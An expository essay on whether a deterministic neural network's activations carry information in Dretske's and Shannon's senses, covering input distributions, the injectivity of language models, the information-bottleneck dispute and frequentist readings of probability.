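# Where the probabilities come from when a deterministic neural network carries information

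## The question: information needs probabilities, and a fixed network seems to have none

Natural information is what one state of the world indicates about another, whether or not anyone intends it to. Smoke indicates that something is burning, and the rings in a stump indicate the age of the tree. Philosophers distinguish this from the meaning of words, which depends on people and can be false. For example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well.

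Many theories explain natural information in terms of probability. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire because it makes fire probable or certain. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now routinely report that a network's internal states carry information about dogs, grammar or the position of pieces on a board. But a trained network computes a fixed function, so the same picture always produces the same internal states. It is therefore unclear where the probabilities come from.

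### A definition in terms of probability

The usual starting point is *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a 1981 book by the American philosopher Fred Dretske. Summing it up for a journal two years later, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, repeated its central definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

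The upright bar means "given". The thing the signal is about is s, F is the property in question, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading raises the probability of petrol to 1, given what the driver already knows.

The information a message carries depends on k, what the receiver already knows. Suppose a chess player learns that the opponent's knight is not on a certain square. This message carries the information that the knight is on a particular other square if the player has already ruled out all the rest, but not if the player has ruled out nothing. This is somewhat awkward, because the theory sets out to explain knowledge but uses knowledge in its first definition. Dretske replied that one can eliminate k by applying the definition again to whatever the receiver knows.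 Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, knows of nobody who has spelled out how to do this.

Information requires certainty because pieces of information have to combine. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a dog (probability 0.91) and the information that it is brown (0.91), yet fail to carry the information that it is a brown dog, since the joint probability may be lower than 0.9. Similarly, C could carry the information that B, and B the information that A, without C carrying the information that A. Information could then be lost in a copy of a copy even though neither act of copying lost it. Dretske also thought any lower threshold arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball blind from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

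The requirement of certainty is hard to meet, however. In *Probability and information*, Suppes (1983) replied that no real Geiger counter is fully efficient, that experimenters expect some false alarms and misses, and that it would be absurd to conclude that the clicks convey no information. In the real world, we should expect information to decay a little along a chain. Several later theories, which Stegmann reviews in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, also reject the requirement of certainty and require only that the signal raise the probability of the condition. Both requirements presuppose that the condition has a probability, so the disagreement matters less here than it might seem.

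Philosophers wanted such a relation because thoughts are about things, and it is hard to see how aboutness fits into nature. Jerry Fodor remarked that when physicists finish their catalogue of basic properties, charm and charge may be on it but aboutness surely won't be. If aboutness is real, it must therefore consist in something else. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, adds that an explanation of a thought's content may not rely on belief, truth or some further content. Information seemed to meet this requirement, since thermometers and tree rings carry it without understanding anything. Dretske held that information was in the world before we were, and that minds were made from it. Carrying information is not enough for having content, because thoughts can be false and natural information, on this account, cannot. Theories of content therefore add other conditions, such as a biological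 function or a history of learning. But the project still requires an account of information that doesn't depend on minds, so the probabilities should not exist only because some mind put them there.

### What it means for an activation to carry information

A neural network is a long calculation. A picture goes in as a list of numbers, a few for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its *weights*, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. The activations of each layer are the input to the next, which has its own weights. The last layer's numbers are the network's answer, such as a score for each of ten kinds of scene. One run of this calculation from input to answer is a *forward pass*. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are mostly good, and afterwards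 the weights normally stay fixed.

Activations, unlike weights, change with every picture, so they are the natural candidates for signals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) draws a parallel with psychology in which the weights would hold standing beliefs, the kind a person has even while asleep, and the activations would hold current judgements.

Suppose that a unit tends to have a high activation when there is a dog in the picture and a low one when there isn't. We can treat all activations above some threshold as the same signal, "the unit is on", and call this class of activations an *activation type*. An observer who can read the unit but can't see the picture can then learn something about whether it contains a dog, much as someone who sees smoke from a distance can learn about a fire. The claim "this activation carries information about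 a dog" doesn't have to mean more than that. It doesn't imply that the network has the concept of a dog, or that its later layers use the unit.

The information may be spread over many units at once, and the usual tool for finding it is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property of the input from the activations alone. Chalmers describes a well-known case in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and then used probes to recover, from its activations, which tiles were on which squares. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues explain that high accuracy indicates that the information is present, while low accuracy suggests that it is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it. Both the survey and *What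 do your logits know?* (2026) caution that probing measures whether information is available, and that the rest of the network may not use it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) nonetheless describes linear probing as a standard tool for reading off what a network's representations encode.

Other researchers look at single units without a probe. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, took an image classifier for scenes such as kitchens and highways and found candidate labels for units in one of its layers. They then collected web pictures for each label and counted how many activated the unit. For the unit labelled "dishwasher", 96.2% of the pictures did. Of the layer's 64 units, 32 met the 80% threshold. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied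 a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They used a measure from information theory to test how closely each unit's activation is associated with particular diagnostic codes, such as transport accidents, in emergency department records.

Philosophers also use information to explain representation. Chalmers writes that in many theories of content, a state represents X when it carries information about X, meaning that it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. People reason the same way when they take a unit that typically fires for cats to represent cats. Chalmers adds that few believe information is enough, and that what the system does with the state must usually count as well. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that an internal state R represents a feature z if it meets four conditions. The first is that R carries information about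 z, and the other three concern whether the system can exploit that information and whether R plays a part in the resulting behaviour. Yetman defines the first condition as mutual information greater than zero, avoiding "knowledge" and "uncertainty" because those words describe mental states and the account has to work at a level below them. Mutual information is defined entirely in terms of probabilities, so the first condition depends on them.

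### The probabilities involved

As a toy example, suppose an album holds 200 pictures, 100 with a dishwasher and 100 without. The unit is on for 96 of the pictures with a dishwasher, roughly as in the test by Sen Sarma and colleagues, and we assume it is also on for 25 of those without. Someone draws a picture at random.

The *probability* of an outcome is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely it is. The probability of drawing a picture that turns the unit on is 121 in 200, or about 0.6. A *conditional probability*, P(A | B), is the probability of A among only the cases where B holds, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). For example, if A is "the unit is on" and B is "the picture has a dishwasher", P(A | B) is 0.96.

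That last number is also a *forward probability*, P(signal | condition). The *inverse probability*, P(condition | signal), is here the probability of a dishwasher given that the unit is on, which is 96 out of 121, or 0.79. The two are easy to confuse. The percentages that Sen Sarma and colleagues report are forward probabilities, while Dretske's definition uses the inverse.

Converting one probability into the other requires the *base rate*, the probability of the condition before any signal arrives, which is 0.5 in this album. Suppose another album has 10,000 pictures, of which only 100 show a dishwasher. The unit behaves just as before, so it is on for 96 of the dishwashers and for a quarter of the other pictures, or 2,475. The inverse probability drops to 96 in 2,571, less than 4%. A high inverse probability can also be uninformative. Stegmann's example is a condition that holds 70% of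 the time whether or not the signal occurs.

The other two notions come from Claude Shannon's communication theory of 1948. *Entropy* measures average uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A throw of a fair die has an entropy of about 2.6 bits. The question "dishwasher or not?" has 1 bit in the first album and only 0.08 in the second, where "not" is nearly always right. *Mutual information* is the part of that uncertainty that goes away, on average, when one learns the value of another variable:

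I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Learning whether the unit is on removes about 0.44 of a bit of uncertainty in the first album and less than 0.02 in the second. Dretske thought such averages were the wrong tool for saying what a signal is about, since there is no average of the news that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married. But the averages and the definition use the same conditional probabilities.

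### Where the chances went

Go back to the figure of 0.96. With a Geiger counter, part of such a figure would come from the instrument, which sometimes misses a particle that did pass through it. The unit in the network has no wobble of that kind. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a neuron as a function, which takes each input to one activation value. Run the same dishwasher picture a thousand times and the unit will be on every time or not once. Given the input, then, the probability that the unit is on is 0 or 1. (Language models usually pick their next word by a weighted lottery, but the draw comes after the activations have done their work, and the word it yields is just more input for the next pass.)

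The 0.96 describes the set of pictures. Ninety-six of the hundred always turn the unit on and four always leave it off, so a probability between 0 and 1 appears only when we pick a picture from the hundred at random. Any other intermediate probability that relates an activation to its input also depends on an *input distribution*, an assignment of probabilities to the inputs the network might receive.

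Dretske's definition has a problem on either reading of k. If k includes the exact picture, and the picture establishes that it contains a dog, then the probability of a dog given k is already 1 and the activation can't raise it. If k leaves the picture out, the definition needs a probability for dogs among the pictures the network might have received, which can't be determined from the weights and the activation. For example, the weights, the unit and the forward probabilities are the same for both albums, but when the unit is on, a dishwasher is fairly likely in one album and very unlikely in the other.

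In practice, researchers get the probabilities by choosing a dataset. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) defines a neuron's activation distribution as the set of values it takes over a "probe dataset" of images, and Knauer and Rodner compute mutual information over the samples in their tables, which they label "empirical". This is fine as engineering, but it is harder to accept for anyone who thinks the information was there before we measured it, because a different choice of images would have given a different amount. The problem is older than the current interest in networks. Barry Loewer pressed Dretske in the 1980s on how to interpret the probabilities, a problem that Cohen mentions and then sets aside. It is harder to set aside for a deterministic network, because the probabilities can't be attributed to noise in the device.

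There are several views about what the input distribution is. On one, the probabilities are relative frequencies in an actual body of data, such as the network's training pictures. On another, they are propensities, the physical tendencies of whatever process feeds the network to produce some inputs more readily than others. On a third view, close to Dretske's own explanation, a probability of 1 is shorthand for a lawful connection, so that the unit would not have been on if there had been no dog. On a fourth, the probabilities are relative to the data that a user of the signal has or might have, so the same activation can carry information for one user and none for another.

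## What follows once an input distribution is given

Once any of the four views has supplied an input distribution, P(x), the remaining arithmetic is the same. Working through it step by step shows which part of the answer comes from the network and which part from the distribution. It also reveals a case in which an activation carries information about practically everything, so learning that it carries information about any particular thing is of little use.

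### The derivation

Let X be the input, T the activation, and f the function that the network computes between them, so that T = f(X). T may be the state of one unit, on or off, or the full list of numbers in a layer. Each input x produces f(x) every time, so

P(t | x) = 1 if f(x) = t, and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who knows the input can work out the activation, so no uncertainty about it remains: H(T | X) = 0. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that knowing T removes as much uncertainty about X as knowing X removes about T. We can therefore write it as

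I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X) = H(T).

The information that an activation carries about the input equals the activation's entropy. A unit that is on for every input carries none. A unit that is on half the time carries 1 bit, the most an on-off unit can carry, regardless of which inputs turn it on. The probability that a unit is on is the sum of P(x) over the inputs that turn it on, so the information it carries depends on the input distribution.

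Usually we care about some condition in the world rather than the whole input. Let Z be such a condition, for example whether the picture shows a dog, and let P(z | x) be the probability of the condition given the input. This is often 0 or 1, since the picture itself settles whether it shows a dog. It can also lie in between, as with the question of whether the dog was hungry. Then

P(z | t) = Σ P(x) P(z | x) / Σ P(x),

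where both sums run over the inputs x for which f(x) = t. In words, we collect all the inputs that yield the activation and ask how much of their total probability goes with the condition. The formula assumes that the condition affects the activation only through the input, which is true of a network that receives nothing else. For the same reason no layer can carry more information about dogs than the picture did, and no layer can carry more than the layer before it. Information theorists call this the *data processing inequality*.

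The network's function f affects P(z | t) only by determining which inputs produce the same activation. How much each of those inputs counts depends on the input distribution P(x).

### A dog detector

Suppose a unit fires for 90% of pictures with a dog and 5% of pictures without one, and 10% of the pictures the network receives show a dog. Out of 1,000 pictures, the unit fires for 90 of the 100 with a dog and 45 of the 900 without one. So 90 of the 135 pictures it fires for show a dog, and P(dog | fires) is 0.67.

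The mutual information takes a little longer. Before we look at the unit, the uncertainty about "dog or not?" is 0.47 bits. If the unit is silent, the probability of a dog falls to about 0.01 and the uncertainty to 0.09 bits. If the unit fires, the uncertainty goes *up*, to 0.92 bits, because odds of two to one are closer to a coin toss than odds of nine to one. Silence is much more common than firing, though, and on average 0.20 bits remain. The unit therefore carries about 0.27 bits about dogs. (This is a good illustration of why Dretske distrusted averages. The firing is the interesting signal, and on its own it makes an observer less certain.)

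If half of the pictures now show a dog, the unit fires for 450 of the 500 dog pictures and 25 of the 500 others. These counts give the right-hand column.

| | 10% dogs | 50% dogs |
|---|---|---|
| How often the unit fires | 0.135 | 0.475 |
| Probability of a dog when it fires | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Probability of a dog when it is silent | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty about dogs beforehand | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
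| Information the unit carries about dogs | 0.27 bits | 0.62 bits |
| Information the unit carries about the whole picture | 0.57 bits | 1.00 bits |

The weights are the same in both columns, as with the two albums. The last row is the unit's entropy. It is larger than the row above because a unit that sometimes fires for wolves, or misses dogs in bad light, also carries some information about wolves and light.

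The 90% and the 5%, like the 0.96 for the dishwashers, are shares of pictures, so they depend on the input distribution as well as on the network. When we went from 10% dogs to 50%, we assumed that the mix of dog pictures stayed the same. If the unit fires for every dog in daylight and for no dog at night, then 90% was the share of daylight pictures among the dog pictures, and a collection of night photographs would bring it down to zero. If we leave out the few dogless pictures that set the unit off, then P(dog | fires) is exactly 1, and the unit meets Dretske's strict definition without any change to the network. Whether we may leave them out depends on which inputs the distribution is supposed to cover.

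### When the activation gives the input away

The dog detector carries partial information because it groups many pictures under "fires". Suppose we stop grouping them and let T be the exact list of numbers in a whole layer.

Take a finite class of inputs, each with some positive probability, and suppose that no two of them produce the same T. (Mathematicians call such a function *injective*.) Pick any activation t that occurs. Exactly one input in the class yields it; call this input x*. Each sum in the formula for P(z | t) then has a single term, and P(x*) cancels:

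P(z | t) = P(x*) P(z | x*) / P(x*) = P(z | x*).

If the input determines whether the condition holds, the right-hand side is 0 or 1. So every activation determines every property that its input determines. By Dretske's definition, the activation for a dog picture carries the information that the picture contains a dog. If the picture also has an odd number of black pixels and its third pixel is lighter than its four-hundredth, the activation carries that information too, provided that none of these three facts was certain beforehand.

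The proof doesn't require training. It usually applies to a network with random weights too, because multiplying two different pictures by the same random weights and adding up the results almost never gives exactly the same activation. Such a network then carries as much information about whether a picture shows a dog as the best classifier does. The activation is like a serial number on the back of a photograph. If every photograph has its own number, someone with the catalogue can use the number to look up what is in the picture.

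The result also no longer depends on the input distribution, except that every input must be possible. But information in this sense no longer distinguishes dogs from odd numbers of black pixels, or a trained network from an untrained one, so it can hardly explain why a state represents one thing and not another. One solution is to count only what a limited decoder could extract, which makes information relative to a user. Another is to go back to grouping activations into types, but then the distribution matters again.

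Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, generally don't discard enough information to avoid this problem. Many of their steps send different numbers to the same result, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the network as a whole generally doesn't merge its inputs. A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the list of numbers at the last one. The theorem covers models that read from left to right, have a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, and consist of smooth ("real-analytic") components. If the starting weights are drawn at random from any distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and the model is trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and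 1, then with probability one, any two different prompts produce different numbers at the last token.

The proof compares two prompts at a time. The difference between their final states is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero everywhere, because we can write down weights that give the two prompts different final states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of landing in the set where the final states coincide. Training doesn't move the weights into that set either, because each step is a smooth transformation that can't map a region with volume to one without. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets without volume also has no volume, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

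The exceptions are contrived or come from rounding. For instance, if someone gives two words in the vocabulary the same starting vector, the model processes them identically.

The "probability one" in this theorem is over starting weights, not prompts. It is an unusual example of a probability about activations that needs no input distribution, but it does not help determine P(dog | fires).

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They ran 100,000 prompts, drawn from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and computer code, through six language models and compared every pair of final states, about 5 billion pairs per model. They found no two alike. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every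 possible next token to each, and compared the results, more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models, again without finding a collision. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the states at every position in one layer. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts, of 20 tokens each, without an error.

The theorem doesn't cover the limited precision with which computers store numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models after they were computed. With 8 bits per number, there were still no collisions among the sampled prompts. With 4 bits, which allow at most 16 different values, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in one Llama model, mainly in the deeper layers. Some collisions must also exist at the ordinary precision of 16 bits. That model's final state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536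 bits, and its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible states. But nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that no one will ever type, and the triviality result only needs distinct states for a class of prompts that people might send.

Other work has drawn the same boundary. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer is invertible only when its inputs are restricted to tokens, rather than arbitrary lists of numbers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that GPT-2 meets the conditions of the theorem, so recovering a prompt has exactly one right answer and the difficulty is in computing it.

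Barez and colleagues say a probe can fail because the information is missing or because the probe is too simple. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the full final state of a language model contains the information, and that a probe or other method that fails simply failed to extract it. If they are right, missing information is almost never the correct explanation, and a probing result must concern something other than Shannon information.

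### The information-bottleneck dispute

Machine-learning researchers had already run into the same problem in a dispute over whether networks learn by forgetting. The idea came from Naftali Tishby and colleagues, who in 1999 proposed the *information bottleneck*, the principle that a good summary T of an input X keeps as much information as possible about a target Y and as little as possible about the rest of X. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a deep network are summaries of this kind, so we could follow training by plotting I(X; T) against I(T; Y) for each layer.

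Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured the information in the layers of small networks whose input was a string of 12 binary digits. They treated all 4,096 possible strings as equally likely. The units used the *tanh* rule, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In their plots, the layers gained information about the labels during a short first phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer second phase. They believed this *compression* was largely why deep networks don't simply memorise their training examples.

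By the derivation above, though, I(X; T) = H(T), and if the 4,096 strings all give different activations, H(T) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits in every layer throughout training. More generally, I(X; T) is log |D| for any data set D of equally likely inputs that the network maps to different activations. For continuous inputs, Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(X; T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the units use an activation function such as tanh. The exact activation then specifies the input to infinitely many decimal places, which takes infinitely many bits.

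Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby got finite, changing values because they sorted each unit's activation into 30 equal bins before calculating. They knew that deterministic functions cause trouble for information measures, and their paper recommends adding a little noise to fix this. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) objected that neither the bins nor the noise is part of the network. The network calculates with the unrounded numbers, so the bins are "somewhat arbitrary", and the compression might be too.

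A model with one tanh unit and one input shows how binning can make a network appear to compress its input. While the unit's weight is small, its activations spread over the middle of the range and fill several bins. As training increases the weight, nearly all of the activations move close to −1 or 1, into the two end bins, and the binned entropy falls to about 1 bit, although the unit hasn't merged any inputs. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so activations don't pile up at the top, and in the ReLU networks tested the information about the input only rose. When the bins were spaced more tightly towards the ends of the tanh range, the compression vanished in most layers of the tanh network too. At full machine precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Two networks that compute the same function can also get different scores, since we can halve a weight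 in one layer and double the corresponding weight in the next without changing any output.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on OpenReview under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", presenting a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried other estimators and still found no compression. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues offered perhaps the most helpful reading of the dispute in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They agreed that I(X; T) is vacuous in a deterministic network, and they showed that the binned figure measures how tightly the activations for inputs of the same class cluster together. Networks do cluster activations this way, but the clustering describes distances between activations rather than how much information they carry.

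In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) trained networks that round every activation to one of 256 values as they run. Because the rounding is part of the network, the entropy can be computed exactly instead of estimated. On the original task, the output layer compressed in all of their experiments. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. A ReLU network that passed handwritten digits through a two-unit layer showed some compression but was only about 90% accurate. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate, and their information stayed at its maximum throughout, even with the rounding. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that they had hoped to settle the controversy but didn't, because whether the compression phase appears depends on the network.

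Researchers have not settled whether networks go through a compression phase during training, or whether compression is linked to better performance on new data. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings to the difficulty of estimating mutual information. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) considers many earlier analyses unreliable even on whether the compression phase exists. It studied networks with two-valued activations, where estimates are reliable, and concluded that compression doesn't necessarily go with better performance on new data. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) nevertheless applies the bottleneck idea to the training of large language models. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a restricted decoder can reconstruct a layer's input instead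 of estimating mutual information.

Both sides accepted the same input distribution, 4,096 equally likely strings, but got different amounts of information because they disagreed about which activations count as the same signal. Calculating the information therefore requires grouping activations into types as well as specifying an input distribution, and somebody has to choose those types unless the network does its own rounding.

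### Randomness in real networks

So far we have assumed that the same input always gives the same activation. Real systems do contain some randomness, and it is natural to hope that it could supply the missing probabilities. In general it can't. If the activation is noisy, P(t | x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the formula becomes

P(z | t) = Σ P(x) P(t | x) P(z | x) / Σ P(x) P(t | x),

with the sums now over all inputs. Noise fills in P(t | x), but P(x) is still there. Imagine a noisy dog detector that has a 90% chance of firing for any given dog picture and a 5% chance for any other. P(dog | fires) is still 0.67 if 10% of the pictures show dogs and 0.95 if half of them do. A Geiger counter is in the same position.

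The clearest case of noise inside a network is *dropout*, a training method that switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. While dropout is on, the same picture can give different activations. Engineers normally turn it off after training, which removes the noise. Researchers can also add noise themselves, as Goldfeld and colleagues did to get finite values for I(X; T). A review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), contrasts this with noise that exists only in the measurement. When the noise feeds into later layers, the mutual information describes the noisy network, which is still different from the deterministic one people use.

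Rounding can make a network's activations differ slightly between two runs on the same prompt. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can matter: in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last decimal place. Chips that do thousands of additions in parallel don't always do them in the same order, and the order can depend on which other requests the machine is handling. For most inputs the variation doesn't matter, since a unit far above its threshold stays above it. For an input right at the threshold, it could decide whether the unit fires, and we could then speak of a probability of firing given the input. The triviality result still holds under such variation. Von Strauss proved that inputs stay distinguishable as long as no activation moves by as much as half the smallest distance between any two activations.

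Language models also choose words at random. Suppose that after some prompt a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.3, and that a certain unit will be on at the next step if the word is "dog" and off if it is "cat". Before the draw, the probability that the unit will be on is 0.7. This is a perfectly good probability about an activation, and it doesn't come from anybody's collection of data. But the drawn word is just more input for the next pass. For text that a model writes itself, then, the sampling procedure supplies part of the input distribution, and someone still has to supply a distribution over the prompts that started it off. (The draw itself normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, which gives the same sequence again if we start it from the same number.)

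The last source is training, since the starting weights and the order in which the network sees its examples are random. Before training, one can ask how probable it is that the network will contain a dog detector, and the theorem about injective language models answers a question of this kind. After training, the function f is fixed, but the randomness can still matter for measuring how much the network has absorbed from its examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) observes that the classical bottleneck treats f as fixed in advance, while in practice the network learns f from the same sample on which researchers then measure the information. Saxe and colleagues suggest that treating the weights as the random quantity may avoid their objection. However, that gives the information between a training set and a network rather than the information a dog detector carries about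 the picture it is shown.

### The probabilities a model outputs

The network's output is another possible source of probabilities. The last step of a classifier or a language model usually turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, such as the 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat" in the example above.

The output probabilities are values of the function f, like the activations before them. For a given prompt, the model assigns 0.7 to "dog" every time, so that value has probability 1. The 0.7 becomes the chance of "dog" when a sampler uses it to draw a word, but it is not the chance that some unit is on for this prompt. Amjad and Geiger use this difference by treating the output as the probabilities of a randomly drawn label. The mutual information between that label and the input is finite, even where the information in the exact output numbers is infinite. Those exact numbers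 may reveal as much about the prompt as the activations do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the injectivity proof under which different prompts almost surely give different output probabilities too.

A classifier's output sometimes equals the probability of a dog given the activation, but whether it does depends on the input distribution. Suppose we add a single output after a dog-detecting unit and train it in the usual way on pictures, half of which show dogs. If 95% of the training pictures that make the unit fire show dogs, the network will learn to output 0.95 when the unit fires. If we then use the same network where only one picture in ten shows a dog, it will still output 0.95 when the unit fires, but about a third of those pictures will have no dog.

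## Frequencies: the probabilities are proportions in the data

On the simplest account, the probabilities are proportions in a collection of inputs. If we run the network on all of them, P(dog | fires) is the share of dog pictures among the pictures that make the unit fire. Philosophers call this view *frequentism*.

### Counting

Frequentism suits a deterministic network well, because a proportion doesn't need anything to happen by chance. It is also objective in a plain sense. Two people who count the same pictures correctly get the same number whatever they believe, and the proportion would be the same if nobody had counted. That is a large attraction for anyone who wants, as Dretske did, information that doesn't depend on minds. (Somebody usually chose the pictures, of course, but the problem of choosing the class is one for every view.)

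Counting also gives inverse probabilities as easily as forward ones. For the dog detector and its 1,000 pictures, the forward probability is the proportion of dog pictures that make the detector fire, and the inverse probability is the proportion of firings that come from dog pictures (90 in 135, or 0.67). Inverse probabilities are harder to explain if probabilities are causal tendencies, because a firing doesn't cause a picture to contain a dog.

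Researchers already do this. The 96.2% for the dishwasher unit is a proportion of web pictures, and a probe's accuracy is a proportion of labelled examples. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) do it most explicitly in *Shannon observables*. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured the information that each layer carries about the digit. To avoid the triviality result, they rounded every activation, both during and after training, to one of eight levels, choosing randomly between the two nearest. They took the 60,000 training images as "the complete population" and gave each one the same probability, whereas most researchers treat their images as a sample from some larger source and estimate the probabilities from that sample. They could therefore calculate the information from the counts, without estimating anything.

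They acknowledge that their figures describe how the network encodes this particular training set, not how it encodes digits it hasn't seen. The two can differ. Their networks classified 99.89% of the training images correctly but only 95.5% of the test images, so the error rate was about forty times as high on the test images. If probabilities are proportions in finite collections, both error rates are correct, and it makes no sense to ask which is the real one.

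Others count examples in data that the network was not trained on. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) computed every information measure on held-out examples, 10,000 of them for handwritten digits but only 114 for a medical data set called WBC. Counting over all the examples instead changed the estimate for the deepest layer by at most 0.031 bits on WBC and 0.020 bits on a set of artificial points. The choice of examples therefore sometimes makes little difference, but this has to be checked.

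The digit study shows how useful such counts can be. Using only the training images, Gutknecht and colleagues calculated, for each unit in a layer, what share of the layer's information about the digit is lost if one can read every unit except that one. They then silenced the units one at a time and measured how much accuracy the network lost on the test images. Silencing units with larger shares generally reduced accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.72), while standard measures of importance, such as the size of a unit's weights, mostly failed to predict the loss. Proportions in one set of images therefore predicted what happened on another. A frequentist can welcome this result but can't explain it from the proportions alone, because proportions in one set of images don't by themselves imply anything about another. The explanation also needs a connection between the two sets, and whether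 that connection is law-like is a separate question.

### A finite collection or an endless run

The two kinds of frequentism give different accounts of the dog detector. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger, 2022) states both as the philosopher Alan Hájek formulated them. According to *finite frequentism*, the probability of an attribute A in a finite class B is the proportion of actual Bs that are A. According to *hypothetical frequentism*, the probability is p if and only if the proportion would converge to p if there were infinitely many Bs.

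On the finite reading, P(dog | fires) is exactly two-thirds for the 1,000 pictures, with no margin of error. Suppose the same source supplies another 1,000 pictures, and the unit fires for 131 of them, of which 84 show dogs. The probability is 0.64 for the second batch and 174 in 266, or 0.65, for the two batches together. It has changed even though the network and the source have not. Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, makes the same point with a coin. After 22 heads in 50 tosses the probability of heads is 0.44, and after 20 more heads in another 50 tosses it is 0.42, which makes probability a "perilously ephemeral" property of whatever collection is at hand. This should be less troubling for a training set, because the training set of a finished network, unlike a series of coin tosses, has stopped growing.

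On the hypothetical reading, the probability is the value that the proportion would approach if pictures of this kind kept coming. The observed 90 in 135 is only evidence of that value, which by the usual statistics is within about 0.08 of 0.67. The second batch changes our estimate but not the probability. This is closer to how engineers think about a test set, and it allows for a data set to be unrepresentative.

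Dretske's own view is hard to pin down. In 2008 the philosopher Hilmi Demir pointed out that Dretske argues against relative frequencies in the 1981 book, yet seems to defend them in the 1983 reply to critics. Dretske's objection in 1981 was that, on a frequency reading, something with a probability of 1 can still fail to happen, whereas he wanted a probability of 1 to rule out mistakes. Suppose the dog detector runs forever and fires for a dogless picture only on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th firing, and so on, doubling each time. After 1,024 firings it has made 11 mistakes, about 1%, and after a million it has made 20. The proportion of dogs among the firings approaches 1, so P(dog | fires) = 1, although the mistakes never stop.

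However, the objection works only against hypothetical frequencies. In a finite collection, a proportion of 1 means there are no exceptions, so one could consistently reject frequencies in an endless run and keep finite proportions. Dretske probably did not have this in mind, because a finite proportion of 1 can be an accident, and he did not want accidents to count as information either.

### Accidents in small classes

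Accidental correlations are easy to produce. Suppose we divide a unit's activations so finely that each activation type occurs only three times in the data. If 10% of the pictures show dogs and the types are unrelated to dogs, about one type in a thousand will have a dog in all three of its pictures. A large layer could easily have 10,000 such types, so we should expect about ten of them to have P(dog | t) = 1. If the probabilities in Dretske's definition are finite frequencies, each of these ten types carries the information that there is a dog. Dividing the activations as finely as possible leads back to the triviality result.

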